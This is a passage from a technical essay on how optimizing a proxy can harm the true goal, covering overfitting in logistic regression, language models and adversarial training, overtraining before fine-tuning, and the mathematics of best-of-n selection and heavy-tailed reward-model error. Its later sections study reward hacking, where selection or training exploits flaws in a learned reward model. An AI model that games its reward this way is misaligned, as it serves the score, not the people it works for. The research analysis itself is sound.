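The divergence can also be extremely slow. With all weights at zero, the model gives each class a probability of one half, so the loss on every example is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the final direction mislabels a fifth of the test examples, each with a u of −0.5 under w, those examples alone raise the average loss above its starting level after about 1,000 steps (ignoring the remainder). If it mislabels a twentieth of them, this takes about a trillion steps. The claim that the goal ends up worse than if nobody had optimized anything is certain to hold eventually for the loss, but many real training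 runs would end long before then.

The theorem guarantees only that accuracy eventually settles. The direction with the widest margin often predicts well, and Soudry and colleagues expect accuracy to improve for many datasets. On noisy data, however, an earlier direction may have been better, and accuracy then declines somewhat before it settles.

They also trained a convolutional network without regularization on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

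| Passes through the data | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled, while the share of mislabelled images fell by more than a quarter. The final loss was still only about half that of a network that gives all ten classes the same probability, which is ln 10 (about 2.3). Judged by validation loss, the network ended worse than at its best but much better than at the start.

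Early stopping on validation loss, the remedy Sohl-Dickstein rates most highly, would have done harm here if accuracy was the goal. Of the six checkpoints in the table, it would have selected the one with 12.4% error over the one with 8.9%. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch validation error instead.

The rise in loss still matters to anyone who relies on the model's probabilities. A doctor would rather see a wrong diagnosis given a probability of 60% than 99.9%. But part of this damage is easy to repair by dividing the network's final scores by a constant, which makes it less confident without changing which class it ranks first. In the logistic example, dividing by ln t would stop the loss from growing. Rescaling would not help Sohl-Dickstein's ten-parameter model, because its predictions between the training points are themselves wrong.

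The proof applies to linear models and a few special cases of deep networks, so the CIFAR-10 run illustrates it rather than confirming it. How the weights grow also depends on the proxy. A penalty on large weights gives the training objective a minimum at finite weights, so the loss on new data can't grow forever.

### Validation loss and test scores in language models

Ni and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models. They trained an autoregressive model with 1 billion parameters for 64 passes through 1.5 billion tokens. Its loss on held-out text began to rise partway through training, but its scores on multiple-choice tests kept improving.

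A multiple-choice test takes the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer. Suppose the correct option has a loss of 2.0 and the best alternative has 2.5, and more training raises these to 3.0 and 4.0. The model now assigns the correct answer a much lower probability, but the gap between the two losses has grown from 0.5 to 1.0. Ni and colleagues measured this pattern in their own model, where the average loss rose on both correct and incorrect options while the gap between them kept widening. They suggest that repetition makes a model overconfident about certain stretches of text, which raises its loss wherever it is wrong.

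Validation loss can also mislead someone comparing different models. When Ni and colleagues trained models on text of low, medium and high quality, the models trained on medium-quality text had the lowest validation loss, although test scores improved with text quality.

An average gap can widen even as the model switches from right to wrong on some questions, so a wider gap doesn't guarantee better accuracy. Test scores do fall eventually. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* reports an experiment in which an autoregressive model's validation loss began to rise after about 10,000 steps, while its accuracy on HellaSwag and PIQA began to decline after about 30,000. HellaSwag asks the model to choose the likeliest continuation of a passage, and PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning. Ni and colleagues also saw scores drop late in a run of 192 passes through half a billion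 tokens, and in a run on Python code, where scores on programming tests fell well after the validation loss had started to rise.

For these models, the choice of goal affected when the decline began but did not prevent it. Someone who stopped the first of these runs at 20,000 steps would have concluded that over-optimization harms the loss but not the accuracy. At 40,000 steps, they would have found that it harms both.

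### Accuracy that improves late

Accuracy on held-out data can also stay flat for most of a training run and then rise. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described this in 2022 and named it "grokking". They trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic, such as division modulo 97, and held out half of the entries. The network learned its training entries almost perfectly within about 1,000 steps, but could barely fill in the held-out entries until about 100,000. Its accuracy on them came close to perfect only after nearly a million steps.

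Logistic regression shows a milder version of this. The direction of the weights approaches its limit at a rate of only 1/ln t, so the decision boundary may keep improving long after the model classifies every training example correctly. This can explain slow gains, but not a jump from near-chance to near-perfect accuracy.

In grokking, held-out accuracy stalls first and improves later, which reverses the order Sohl-Dickstein describes. A developer who stopped training during the stall would have missed nearly all of the improvement. The task is unusual, though, because one exact rule determines every entry in the table, so grokking is weak evidence about noisy data.

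### Accuracy under attack

An adversarial attack alters an input slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. For example, an attacker might be allowed to change each colour value in a photograph by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. Adversarial training prepares a network for such attacks by training it on altered images. At each training step, an attack algorithm searches for the permitted change to each image that raises the loss the most. The goal is to achieve a low robust error, where robust error is the share of test images that the network mislabels under attack.

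At the time, researchers routinely trained ordinary image classifiers for as long as they could, because accuracy on new images seldom suffered. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that accuracy under attack did suffer. They tested two kinds of attack on four sets of images: SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. One kind limits the change to each colour value, and the other limits the total size of the change. The table gives the lowest robust error during training and the error at the end:

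| Images | Limit per colour value: lowest | Final | Limit on total change: lowest | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 63.0% | 94.8% |

After falling earlier in training, robust error rose in all eight cases, by 1.2 to 31.8 percentage points. No network ended with a higher robust error than it started with, but the largest rise erased most of the earlier improvement. For comparison, a classifier that always gives the same answer is immune to attack but mislabels about 90% of images when there are ten classes, and 99.9% with ImageNet's thousand.

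The decline also occurred with other networks and training methods. Rice and colleagues trained convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-10, and each finished training with a robust error well above its lowest. Wider networks reached lower errors, so Sohl-Dickstein's remedy of a larger model improved the result but did not prevent the decline. Changing the step-size schedule smoothed the error curve, but the error still rose. With TRADES, a more elaborate form of adversarial training, it rose from 44.1% to 50.6%.

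On a smaller network, regularization helped less than early stopping, which gave a robust error of 46.9%. Rice and colleagues tuned two penalties on the weights and two ways of distorting the training images, and the final errors ranged from 48.8% to 55.2%. Only extra data clearly beat early stopping. After they added 500,000 images labelled by another classifier, the error fluctuated but performance did not decline severely, and the best checkpoint reached 40.2%. This agrees with the regression formula, in which more examples leave less noise for the model to absorb.

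These results are good evidence that a bounded goal can decline in many settings, but they don't isolate the effect of the goal, because adversarial training also changes the proxy. Robust accuracy may behave differently from ordinary accuracy because it is a worst-case measure. An image counts as an error if any permitted change fools the network, so a small irregularity anywhere near the image is enough. Fitting the training data too closely could create many such irregularities without changing how the network labels unaltered images. Rice and colleagues concluded that neither classical statistics nor modern deep learning fully explained what they saw.

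### Performance after further training

Developers usually fine-tune a pre-trained language model before releasing it. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, such as conversations that teach it to follow instructions. Pre-training loss is still the proxy, but the goal is now performance after fine-tuning.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) studied OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its pre-training. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on conversations, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse than the one from 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint was about as good as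 the one from 1.5 trillion, so the second half of pre-training brought no benefit that lasted through fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining", which overstates a loss of a few percent.

The effect of longer pre-training depended on the goal here too. When the same checkpoints were fine-tuned to answer questions about images, scores on that task kept improving with longer pre-training, while accuracy on PIQA declined.

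The effect did not appear in OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, at up to 3 trillion training tokens. This is weak evidence that larger models avoid the effect, because 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for OLMo-7B, compared with about 3,000 for the 1-billion-parameter model.

Their explanation is that longer pre-training makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. To test this, they trained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens and added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise did more damage the longer the pre-training had been. The loss of the noisy model fell and then rose, because the damage eventually grew faster than the model improved. Fine-tuning with a fixed step size had a similar effect. When they instead chose the best step size for each model, enough pre-training still worsened performance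 on the fine-tuning task for two of six datasets, and on the original kind of text for four.

A simplified network that learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest, shows when this must happen. Suppose the network learns a feature in pre-training at its correct strength, p, which lowers the pre-training error by p². Fine-tuning then changes the strength to f, the value that suits the new task, which raises the pre-training error by (f − p)². Had the network not learned the feature in pre-training, fine-tuning would have left it at zero. Learning it therefore does net harm when (f − p)² > p², which for positive strengths means f > 2p. Springer and colleagues assume a mismatch of this kind, and no penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights, in their proof that decline is inevitable. When the two tasks are similar, longer pre-training can keep helping.

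Later work disputes what causes the harm more than whether it occurs. Developers usually shrink the step size towards the end of pre-training because this lowers the loss. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the harm to this practice rather than to the number of tokens alone. One model they studied, SmolLM3-3B, had a constant step size for most of its pre-training. When the step size began to shrink, the damage from fine-tuning and the model's sensitivity to noise in its weights both jumped. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

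Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pre-trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, some with a shrinking step size and some with a constant one. Before fine-tuning, the larger model with a constant step size scored on average 0.8 points below the best of the others its size. After fine-tuning, it scored 1.1 points above the best of them. The smaller model with a constant step size went from 1.7 points below to 0.3 points above. A lower pre-training loss thus went with a worse final model even when the number of tokens was the same.

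The schedule may not be the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues' small models all finished training with a step size of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were still more fragile. But a longer run also spends more steps at small step sizes, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the schedule from that of the extra tokens.

Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with different step sizes and found that, at the same fine-tuning loss, smaller steps preserved more of the models' general abilities. Two models with the same proxy score can therefore differ in how much the optimization harmed another goal.

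Long pre-training can still be worthwhile despite this harm. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) compares small models trained on many tokens with models trained at the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio, which is roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The best overtrained models still performed better after fine-tuning, although the ideal amount of overtraining was slightly lower than before fine-tuning. This is compatible with the decline in OLMo-1B, which began at about 2,500 tokens per parameter. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) reports a related drawback, which is that its overtrained models gained less from a second stage of pre-training.

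### What exposes a goal to decline

A bounded goal can still fall, as robust accuracy does, but the bound limits how far. Whether a goal falls depends more on whether it is affected by something that continued training changes and the proxy doesn't constrain. On separable data, training keeps making the model more confident, which must eventually worsen test loss but not accuracy, because accuracy doesn't depend on confidence. Performance after fine-tuning depends on how well the model withstands changes to its weights, which pre-training loss does not measure.

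Worst-case goals are more vulnerable to over-optimization because they are sensitive to more things. Robust error is never lower than ordinary error on the same test, because the attacker can leave the image unaltered. Averages of unbounded quantities are also vulnerable, because a few confidently wrong predictions can outweigh many good ones. Accuracy avoids this problem by counting each mistake once, however confident the model was.

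In the CIFAR-10 run, validation loss got worse while accuracy improved, with the same network, dataset and proxy. This is direct evidence against the claim that the goal doesn't matter. Accuracy might also have fallen with more training, as it did on HellaSwag and PIQA. But in logistic regression on separable data, further training can't change the accuracy once the direction of the weights has settled.

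## Selecting the best-scoring candidate and the shape of the proxy's error

Best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring of a model's answers without changing the model. Its effect on the goal therefore depends only on how the candidates' scores relate to their true values, whereas the effect of training also depends on the model's size, its design and how fast its parts learn. This makes it possible to work out exactly when selection must harm the goal, when it may and when it can't.

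### The winner's percentile

An answer's percentile, u, is the probability that another random answer from the model to the same question has a lower proxy score. If there are no ties, a random answer is equally likely to have any percentile between 0 and 1. The highest-scoring of n random answers falls below percentile u only if all n do, which has probability u^n. Differentiating u^n gives the probability density of the highest-scoring answer's percentile, n·u^(n−1), which becomes concentrated near 1 as n grows.

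Let v(u) be the average true value of the answers at percentile u. The winner's expected true value is the average of v(u), weighted by n·u^(n−1). The model's architecture can change v(u), because different models give different answers, but it can't affect the result in any other way. Two models with the same v(u) therefore have the same curve of goal against n. For any model, the KL divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n, the formula that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses, which gives 0.64 nats at n = 4 and 2.9 nats at n = 50.

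Suppose that true value equals u below the 95th percentile and 0 above it. The proxy ranks 95% of the answers perfectly but gives its highest scores to the worthless 5%. The chance that none of the n candidates comes from that 5% is 0.95^n. When none does, the winner's average value is 0.95 × n/(n+1). The winner's expected true value is the product of the two, n/(n+1) × 0.95^(n+1). It starts at 0.451 for n = 1, peaks at 0.619 for n = 4, drops below its starting value at n = 14 and is 0.072 at n = 50.

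A rarer fault delays the decline without preventing it:

| Share of answers that are worthless but score highest | Value at n = 1 | Best n | Value at best n | First n with a value below the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.451 | 4 | 0.619 | 14 |
| 1% | 0.490 | 9 or 10 | 0.814 | 69 |
| 0.1% | 0.499 | 31 | 0.938 | 693 |

If the faulty share is f, the expected value peaks at about n = 1/√f and drops below its starting level at about n = 0.7/f. In all three cases, it approaches zero as n grows. A developer who tested the last proxy with up to 30 candidates would see only improvement.

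As n grows, the winner's percentile approaches 1, so the goal's value approaches the average true value of the very highest-scoring answers. The goal ends lower than it started if those answers are worse than the model's average answer. How well the proxy ranks the other answers doesn't affect the final value.

### Errors that do no harm

A proxy's errors affect best-of-n only if they change how the answers are ranked, so a proxy can be wrong about every answer and still be safe to optimize. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the goal plus a constant. It overstates every answer's value but ranks the answers exactly as the goal does, so best-of-n picks the same answer as it would with a perfect proxy. The same is true of a proxy that doubles the goal.

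Wahi also works out an example with five possible answers, in which the goal and the model stay the same and only the proxy changes. The model gives the answers with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%, and their true values are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. One proxy's scores rise in that order, so its two highest-scoring answers are rare and have low true values. Selection raises the expected value from 0.3085 to about 0.680 at n = 8. The expected value then declines towards 0.1, dropping below its starting point at n = 87. The other proxy gives its highest score to the most common answer, whose true value is 0. The expected value then falls as soon as selection begins, to 0.18 at n = 2, and never rises above its starting point.

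### Error that is independent of the goal

Many real proxies contain an error that looks like noise, such as a judge's passing mood. Suppose the proxy is the goal plus an error that is independent of the goal, so that good and bad candidates are equally likely to be scored too high. If both are normally distributed, every increase in proxy score raises the expected goal by a fixed share of that increase, Var(goal)/(Var(goal) + Var(error)). With equal variances, the share is one half. The best-scoring of 100 candidates then has an expected true value about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, and the best-scoring of 1,000 about 2.3. Noisier proxies give smaller gains, but the share is always positive, so choosing a higher proxy score never lowers the expected goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured curves in which the goal does fall, and concludes that its reward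 models must have errors of some other kind.

The shape of the error changes this result. Suppose selection keeps every candidate whose score is above a threshold t. Raising t has much the same effect as raising n. A candidate with true value g passes if its error is greater than t − g. Suppose also that half of the candidates have a true value of 1 and the other half 0. The first column of results is for a normal error with mean 0 and variance 1. The second is for an exponential error, which exceeds x with probability e^(−x). The third is for a power-law error, which is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger x with probability 1/x³.

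| Threshold | Expected goal, normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.997 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 10 | Over 0.999 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 100 | Over 0.999 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

If the proxy's error is normally distributed, a candidate with a true value of 0 is much less likely to score above a high threshold than a candidate with a true value of 1, and its relative disadvantage grows as the threshold rises. If the error follows a power law, that disadvantage shrinks instead. At a threshold of 100, for example, the better candidate needs an error above 99 and the worse one needs an error above 100. These are almost equally likely, so selecting for a high score barely favors the better candidate.

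The error's hazard rate determines how the expected goal changes as the threshold rises. The hazard rate at x is the error's probability density at x divided by its chance of exceeding x. Where this rate rises with x, as it does everywhere for a normal distribution, a higher threshold favours better candidates more strongly, and the expected goal can't fall. If the rate is constant, as in the exponential case, the expected goal levels off. If the rate falls in the tail, as it does for power laws, the expected goal falls once the threshold is high enough.

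El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify these outcomes by the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers, calling the effect weak when the correlation approaches zero and strong when it becomes negative. It becomes negative when the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. A poor candidate needs a larger error than a good one to pass the threshold, and power-law errors that pass tend to overshoot by an amount proportional to their size. The poor candidates that pass therefore score higher on average than the good ones. As selection strengthens, the expected goal rises almost to 1, falls sharply, and ends at its value without selection, so this "strong" effect is milder than the one Sohl-Dickstein predicts in his main text.

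This can happen even when the overall correlation between proxy and goal is high. For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 can become counterproductive when a developer keeps fewer than about half of the candidates. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and safely keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits correspond to picking the best of roughly 2, 7 and 100 candidates. If the error were normally distributed, a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 would be safe for any number of candidates.

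The goal's distribution matters too. When the goal also follows a power law and has the heavier tail, extreme scores come mostly from exceptional candidates, and the correlation between proxy and goal among top scorers approaches 1. When the error has the heavier tail, the decline can still begin very late. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, where the error's standard deviation was 1/256 of the goal's, the decline began only when selection kept about one candidate in four million.

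In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general versions of the two extremes. An error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If the error is independent of the goal, heavy-tailed in a slightly stricter sense, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, the expected goal returns to its starting value as the threshold rises. If the error's tail instead shrinks faster than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal grows without limit. They call the first outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", which is misleading because the goal ends no worse than it began.

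El-Mhamdi and Hoang also tried a log-normal error, whose logarithm is normally distributed. Their numerical computations suggested that the goal rises, falls and then rises again, although they warn that the computations may be unreliable. When the goal is bounded, a second rise could not last, because log-normal errors then meet the conditions of Kwa and colleagues' theorem and the goal must eventually return to its starting value.

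### Heavy tails and KL divergence

KL divergence is also a poor measure of optimization pressure when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Developers often penalize KL divergence during reinforcement learning to keep the model close to its initial behaviour, where the proxy is more reliable. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the initial model's scores are heavy-tailed, models exist with arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the initial model.

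Suppose that a score exceeds x with probability 1/x³, so a score above a million has a probability of one in 10^18. A model that produces an answer that scores above a million once in every 100,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by more than 10. Its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.0003 nats, because it so rarely behaves differently. If the enormous scores come from error, the average true value hardly changes.

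The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to increase both the score and the KL divergence, in which case performance on the goal could still improve.

They also looked for heavy tails in two real reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 short texts written by a chatbot with the larger one. Most of the scores looked roughly normal, though the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then used a search algorithm to look for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one found was so improbable that a chatbot changed to produce it 1% of the time would diverge from its original behaviour by more than 13 nats, while the chatbot's average score would rise by less than 0.03.

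This is good evidence that heavy tails didn't matter much for these two models. It is weaker evidence about proxies in general, since the researchers examined only two, and they measured the tail of the score rather than of the error. Light-tailed scores suggest a light-tailed error but do not prove it. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that the errors of real reward models are independent of the goal.

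### Why independent error can't push the goal below its start

In every example with independent error, the goal ended at or above its starting value. This holds for any distributions of the goal and the error, as long as the two are independent. If one of the n candidates had a higher true value, with its error and all the other candidates unchanged, its score would be higher, which could only help it win. The chance p(g) that a candidate with true value g wins therefore never falls as g rises.

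The winner's expected true value is n times the average of g × p(g), where p(g) is the probability that a candidate with true value g wins. If p(g) rises with g, the average of their product is at least the product of their averages. The average of p(g) is 1/n, because exactly one of the n candidates wins. The winner's expected true value is then at least n × (average of g) × (1/n), which is the average true value of the candidates.

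The argument holds even if the error is large, asymmetrical or heavy-tailed. It also covers selection by threshold and any method that reweights each answer's probability by an increasing function of its score. It concerns averages, so a single round of selection can still pick a bad candidate. It also assumes that the candidates are independent draws from the same model.

Under selection, noise alone can cause a decline from the peak, but it can never make the average outcome worse than doing nothing. That worse outcome, which Sohl-Dickstein describes in his main text, requires an error that depends on the goal, so that the proxy tends to overrate poor candidates more than good ones. The proxy with the worthless top 5% has this kind of error because it overrates only worthless answers.

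### When worse candidates get larger errors

Selecting for a high proxy score can still improve the goal when the proxy's error depends on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi let a normally distributed error be correlated with a normally distributed goal. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, each additional point of proxy score raises the expected goal by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which makes this slope positive whatever the correlation, so the expected goal keeps rising under selection.

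Without that assumption, the slope can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so the goal falls by a quarter of a point for every point gained on the proxy. But the slope is the same at every score, so the goal falls from the start instead of rising to a peak first. A developer could discover the problem by checking a random sample of candidates, because the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated before any selection.

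The danger can be much harder to detect when the error is heavy-tailed. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the error has the same mean (zero) and variance for good, middling and bad candidates, so comparing those statistics would not reveal the problem. The error differs only in its tails, which are heavier for worse candidates, so extreme scores come increasingly from terrible candidates. The goal in this case has no lower limit, and its expected value falls towards minus infinity as selection tightens.

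Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the goal is never negative and starts with an average of 1. The lower a candidate's true value, the larger its error tends to be. Candidates with errors above x have an average true value of (η/x)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and b here sets how quickly the error's tail thins out. With η = 1 and b = 3, candidates with errors above 10 are worth 0.01 on average. With b = 5, a lighter tail, they are worth only 0.0001. The average true value falls to zero in both cases as x grows, but faster with the lighter tail. A lighter tail therefore doesn't guarantee less harm when error and goal depend on each other.

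In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) study questions with right and wrong answers, where best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that scores are normally distributed within each group, and that right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more. Adding candidates improves accuracy at first, because the difference in averages matters more when there are few. As the number grows, the wider spread matters more, and accuracy falls toward zero because the highest score almost always belongs to a wrong answer.

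The highest-scoring wrong answer scores as high as the highest-scoring right one at roughly n = exp(D²/(2S²)) candidates, where D is the difference between the average scores and S is the difference between the standard deviations. With D = 1, this is about 7 candidates if S = 0.5, about 3,000 if S = 0.25, and about 270,000 if S = 0.2. A small difference between two proxies can therefore determine whether a developer ever sees the decline. If the scores of right answers vary at least as much as those of wrong ones and are higher on average, accuracy rises towards 100% instead.

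Yano and colleagues also show that accuracy improves between n = 1 and n = 2 exactly when a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. Developers commonly judge a reward model by how often it ranks a pair of answers correctly. That test predicts the effect of moving from n = 1 to n = 2 well, but it is a poor guide to the extreme scores that determine the outcome at large n.

They propose a way to stop in time without knowing which answers are right. The method fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores, assumes the one with the higher average belongs to the right answers, and estimates the turning point from the fit. That assumption could fail on hard questions, where a proxy may give a common wrong answer the higher average score.

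Some writers expect the harmful kinds of error to be typical in practice. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that a decline is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because human preferences have many dimensions that a proxy doesn't constrain, and nobody can measure the tail of the resulting error in advance. The first reason has some force, since an error that comes from neglecting part of the goal is unlikely to be independent of the goal. The second is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a decline is likely, because a tail that nobody can measure in advance might be light.

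### How often the goal can turn

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tried to describe every possible shape of the curve. Their theorem says that the expected true reward, as a function of n, either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. This allows four regimes, and simple choices of v(u) produce all of them:

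| Regime | True value at percentile u | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 14 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | u | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Rise, then fall | u below 0.95, 0 above | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Fall, then rise | 1 − u below 0.95, 1 above | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Immediate fall | 1 − u | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

In the third regime, which Khalaf and colleagues call "reward grokking", the proxy ranks most answers backwards but gives the very best ones the highest scores. A developer who selected from only four candidates would abandon the proxy, although selecting from fifty would give excellent results.

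The theorem assumes that no two answers have the same proxy score and that the true reward is bounded. It also requires the winner's percentile to shift upwards in a regular way as optimization increases, which best-of-n satisfies. Khalaf and colleagues defend the assumption of bounded reward by arguing that true rewards come from human judgments on finite scales, such as star ratings.

The theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result. Steady gain is one of the four possible outcomes, and the assumptions neither rule it out nor make it rare. A decline is inevitable only if the highest-scoring answers are worse than those that win at a smaller n, which is an additional condition on the proxy that the theorem does not assume. At most, the theorem would show that once performance on the goal has risen and begun to fall, drawing more candidates won't reverse the decline.

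Even the claim that expected true value changes direction at most once as n grows is too strong. Suppose that true value is 1 between the 30th and 80th percentiles of proxy score and between the 98th and 99.5th, and 0 everywhere else. The expected true value of the best-scoring of n candidates is then 0.8^n − 0.3^n + 0.995^n − 0.98^n. It rises from 0.515 at n = 1 to 0.580 at n = 2, falls to 0.223 at n = 14, recovers to 0.473 at n = 100 and drops to 0.082 at n = 500. This example satisfies all the assumptions, but the expected value changes direction three times. The published proof wrongly applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with n. The conclusion does hold if v(u), the true value at percentile u, changes direction at most once.

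Khalaf and colleagues distinguish the regimes by whether true reward rises or falls at the very lowest and very highest percentiles, but this test isn't reliable either. In the example with the worthless top 5%, true value rises at the bottom and is flat at the top. They would therefore classify this as a steady gain, although the expected value falls almost to zero.

In their first experiment, the researchers generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and scored them with a reward model. They set the true reward equal to this score except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. The true reward rose and then fell as n increased. Because the researchers built the fault into the proxy, the result demonstrates the mathematics but is not evidence of how often such faults occur.

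The experiment also tested a remedy, soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n candidates at random, with a preference for high scores. When the fault affected only the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen strength of preference gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards. Another experiment used proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with a larger reward model standing in for the goal. Where the true reward rose and then fell, the researchers could reach the peak by tuning n or the strength of the preference. Tuning requires some true scores, so it helps only developers who can measure the goal at least once.

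*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives a better idea of how the effect looks in cases that weren't chosen to show it. It tested models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions, using a verifier with one of three kinds of error to score the candidate actions. Across all 60 cases, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. A perfect verifier would have raised it to 49.8%. The errors therefore removed almost half of the possible gain, but on average they did not cause a decline.

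Performance on individual tasks could still fall sharply. In one group of tasks, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, while safety violations rose from 10% to 18%. On a task in which the robot hands over a soda, completion fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. The researchers chose these cases because they showed the effect more clearly, so large declines do happen but may not be typical. An average over many tasks can hide such declines, which matters to anyone who relies on the robot for one particular task.

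### Test sets that researchers use again and again

A small error limits the damage whatever its shape. If the proxy's error always lies within a range of width W, selection can't lower the expected goal by more than W, because it can't lower the expected proxy score. Wahi derives a tighter limit for weak selection, in which the gap between proxy and goal can't widen by more than W × √(KL/2). This limit is 0.31W for the best of two candidates and 0.56W for the best of four.

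Machine-learning research provides a long-running natural experiment with weak selection and small errors. Thousands of researchers have compared their models on the same public test sets and built on the ones that scored highest. The proxy is accuracy on the test set, and the goal is accuracy on all images of the same kind. If a model's true accuracy is 90% and the test set has 10,000 images, chance moves its score by about 0.3 percentage points. The best of 1,000 equally good models would score about 1 point above its true accuracy, or less if the models tend to fail on the same images.

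If the models' true accuracies instead vary by about 3 points, then by the formula for normal errors, 99% of any improvement in score is real. This kind of selection should therefore slightly overstate the winners' accuracy but not lead to worse winners.

Two studies from 2019 support this prediction. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images. However, models that had improved on the old test set improved even more on the new one. If the drop came from over-optimization, with years of selection favouring models that merely suited the old images, later gains should have shrunk or disappeared on the new ones. The researchers attributed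 the drop to the new images being slightly harder.

Roelofs and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors could repeatedly check their scores on one set of data, but a separate set, used only once, decided the final ranking. The researchers compared the two sets of scores and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though competitors had a strong incentive to raise the scores they could see.

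These results depend on the test examples staying out of the training data. A model that has memorized the answers scores higher without becoming more accurate on new examples, and the boost can be far larger than chance would produce. If weaker models gain more from memorizing than stronger ones, the error is no longer independent of the goal, and the top scorer can be a worse model.

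## Learned reward models across sizes and optimizers

Nobody knows the shape of a reward model's errors in advance. To find out whether those errors cause the goal to decline, researchers have to optimize against the reward model and measure the goal as they go.

### A model in place of human judges

Measuring the goal with people is expensive because the differences are often small, so each point on a curve takes many judgments. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters to define the goal. Its score is the gold reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold reward as preferred. They then trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing.

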